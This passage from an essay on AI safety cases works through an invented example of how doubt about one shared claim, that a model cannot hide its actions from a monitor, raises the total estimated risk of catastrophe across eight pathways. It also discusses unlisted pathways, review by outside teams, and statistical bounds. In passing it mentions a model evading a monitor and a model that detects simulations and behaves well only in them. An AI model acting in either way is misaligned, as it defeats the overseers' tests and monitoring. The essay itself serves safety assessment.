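Suppose a company wants to deploy an AI agent and will accept at most a 2% chance of catastrophe. Its safety case lists eight pathways to catastrophe, and every rebuttal relies on the claim that the model cannot hide its actions from a monitor. If the claim is true, each pathway has a 0.1% chance of leading to catastrophe. If it is false, each has a 10% chance. The company thinks there is a 10% chance that the claim is false.

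If the company takes the claim for granted and treats the pathways as independent, the total is 1 − 0.999⁸, or 0.8%. That is well below the threshold. Including the doubt about the claim, and still treating the pathways as independent once its truth or falsity is settled, gives

total risk = 0.9 × (1 − 0.999⁸) + 0.1 × (1 − 0.9⁸) = 6.4%

This is eight times the original figure and more than three times the threshold. Checking each pathway separately would not have revealed the problem, even with the doubt included, because the average risk from one pathway is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 10%, or 1.09%, still below the 2% threshold.

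Other assumptions about dependence, with each pathway's overall probability still at 1.09%, give different totals:

| How the pathways relate | Total risk |
|---|---|
| They always occur together | 1.1% |
| They are independent once the truth of the claim is settled | 6.4% |
| They are fully independent | 8.4% |
| No two can occur together | 8.7% |

The system would meet the threshold only if the pathways nearly always occurred together. A company relying on this would need to give evidence for it.

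Mapping the shared claim shows where further work would help most. About 5.7 of the 6.4 percentage points of risk come from cases in which the claim is false. Halving the 0.1% figure for every pathway would lower the total only to 6.1%, but halving the chance that the claim is false would lower it to 3.6%. To get the risk from the listed pathways below 2%, the company would need to reduce that chance from 10% to about 2%.

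### Pathways that are not on the list

Adding an independent 1% chance of failure through unlisted pathways raises the total risk from 6.4% to 7.3%. If the unlisted pathways also depended heavily on the claim, their failures would often occur alongside those from the listed pathways, and the total would be slightly below 7.3%. For example, if the chance of an unlisted failure were 0.1% when the claim is true and 9.1% when it is false, the average would still be 1%, but the total would be 6.9%.

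An allowance of 1% takes up half of the 2% threshold. If the allowance is treated as an independent risk, the company would have to reduce its doubt about the shared claim to under 0.4% to meet the threshold. The size of the allowance therefore deserves as much scrutiny as the estimates for the listed pathways.

Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators review a "risk case" alongside each safety case. Outside experts would argue that the system is dangerous, the developer would reply, and the regulator would decide after hearing both sides. Clymer and colleagues compare this to putting the AI on trial. The idea comes from Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006.

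Feakins and colleagues object that industry authorities, including the UK Ministry of Defence, have reviewed and rejected risk cases. They also point out that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases rather than accompany them. This history is a reason for caution about risk cases, but it is weaker evidence against the more modest proposal of asking a second team to look for missing pathways, as the outside reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case did.

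If the second team works without seeing the developer's list, the overlap between the two lists gives a rough idea of how much both have missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations, by marking the animals in one catch and counting the marked ones in the next. Suppose the second team finds six pathways, four of which are among the developer's eight. The second team has found half of the developer's pathways. If it has also found half of all the pathways, the total is 12. The two teams have found ten between them, so two are still missing.

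This estimate will probably be too low, because both teams are likely to notice the most obvious dangers and overlook the same obscure ones. It also does not measure how probable the two missing pathways are. A small overlap would still be a clear sign that the list is far from complete.

### Estimating the whole directly

The company could also ask people who have not seen its figures how likely the system is to cause a catastrophe through any pathway. Its own figures, including the allowance for unlisted pathways, are consistent with any total from 1.1% to 9.7%. An answer of 0.5% would conflict with those figures, while 15% would mean that the people asked had thought of more pathways or considered the listed ones more dangerous.

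An answer of 3% would be within the bounds but less than half of 7.3%. The two groups should then compare their reasons, especially their doubts about the shared claim. Averaging the two answers instead would hide the disagreement. Neither method is reliable enough to show which answer is right, because the physicians' separate estimates added up to too much and the shortened car diagram lowered people's estimates of the whole.

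### What the case leaves out

A total risk estimate covers only the risks within the scope of the safety case. Buhl and colleagues sketch an example whose scope allows for a year of expected gains from better prompts and supporting software, as well as some additional training. Once the system exceeds those allowances, the developer has to prepare a new case. Goemans and colleagues draw the excluded claims in the same diagram as the rest of the argument, so readers can see what another safety case would have to establish.

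Leaving pathways out of a safety case can hide risk. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that developers may define a convenient context that is narrower than the one in which people will use the system. Suppose the invented case leaves out misuse by customers, which carries an independent 3% risk. The company's 7.3% would be correct for its stated scope, but the total risk to consider when deciding whether to release the system would be 10.1%.

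An assessment can often reasonably exclude some dangers, because other teams may be best able to assess them. Anthropic, for example, assesses misalignment and weapons risks separately. If each assessment lists what it excludes, the person making the final decision can check that another assessment covers each exclusion.

### The objection that the numbers are invented

The 10% chance that the company's shared claim is false and the 1% allowance for unlisted pathways are both guesses, so the 7.3% total looks much more exact than it is. Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative threshold because, they argue, a numerical one would suggest a level of rigour that AI evaluations cannot yet support.

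A range reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure. If the chance that the claim is false could be anywhere from 2% to 30%, the listed risk could be anywhere from 1.9% to 17.6%. That range is too wide to be a useful forecast, but it shows that the original 0.8% is far too low even if the claim is 98% certain. It also shows which guess matters most. The broad bands that Wisakanto and colleagues use serve a similar purpose, since choosing between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 requires less precision than choosing between 1% and 1.2%.

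Numbers can also be useful for comparisons when nobody trusts their absolute values. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to a safety case about cyber misuse. It leaves open whether the resulting probabilities are worth the effort, but says comparative judgements should help with deployment decisions either way. In the invented example, a reader could distrust every figure and still accept that checking the shared claim is more valuable than refining one of the eight rebuttals.

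Verbal ratings avoid false precision, but the risks still have to be combined. A reader who sees eight pathways rated "low" must judge by intuition whether the total is low. Goemans and colleagues suggest that future work could assign probabilities to claims and carry them through the argument.

The objection is strongest when a case passes automatically because its calculated total is below a limit. A developer who knows the limit is 2% can choose guesses that produce a total of 1.9%. A reviewer should therefore be able to change each input and see how the total changes, and should look closely at any case that passes narrowly.

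### The objection that no system could pass

Adding upper limits on many risks can produce a high total even for a perfectly safe system. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 simulated deployments for each of 50 pathways and sees no catastrophes. For each pathway, the developer can be 95% confident that the risk is below about 0.1%. The 50 limits add up to 5%, more than twice the company's threshold. Testing more pathways would raise the total further, so the developer would have an incentive to keep the list short.

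In this example, the problem is the way the limits are combined. Adding them assumes that every pathway is as dangerous as its test results could plausibly allow, all at the same time. If the 50 risks really added up to 0.1%, the chance of seeing no catastrophe in any of the 150,000 simulations would be about

e^(−3,000 × 0.001) = e^(−3) = 5%

If the sum were larger, a clean result would be even less likely. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the 50 risks add up to less than about 0.1%, the same limit as for one pathway. This limit does not rise if the developer tests more pathways equally thoroughly and gets equally clean results.

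This calculation is valid only if the simulations are independent and resemble real deployments. A model that detects simulations and behaves well in them would invalidate all 50 sets of tests. More simulations of the same kind would not reduce that risk, so the developer has to estimate it separately and add it to the total.

When such test data are not available, the sum of the upper limits can still serve as a first screen. A system passes if the sum is below the threshold, without any further argument about dependence. A higher sum needs closer study, since the true total may be much lower. The developer might show that the pathways overlap, that one safeguard blocks several of them, or that staff would respond to a failed attempt before another could succeed.

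Regulators also have alternatives to a fixed limit. Feakins and colleagues note that if existential catastrophe counts as infinitely severe, even a negligible chance of it makes a system unacceptable on a conventional scale of risk. They point to the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", under which the person responsible may accept a remaining risk if reducing it further would cost grossly more than the benefit. Someone must still judge how much risk is acceptable, which requires an estimate of the total risk.

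Some systems should fail the checks. The company in the invented case exceeds its threshold because it is only 90% sure of a claim on which all eight rebuttals depend, not because it used overly cautious limits.
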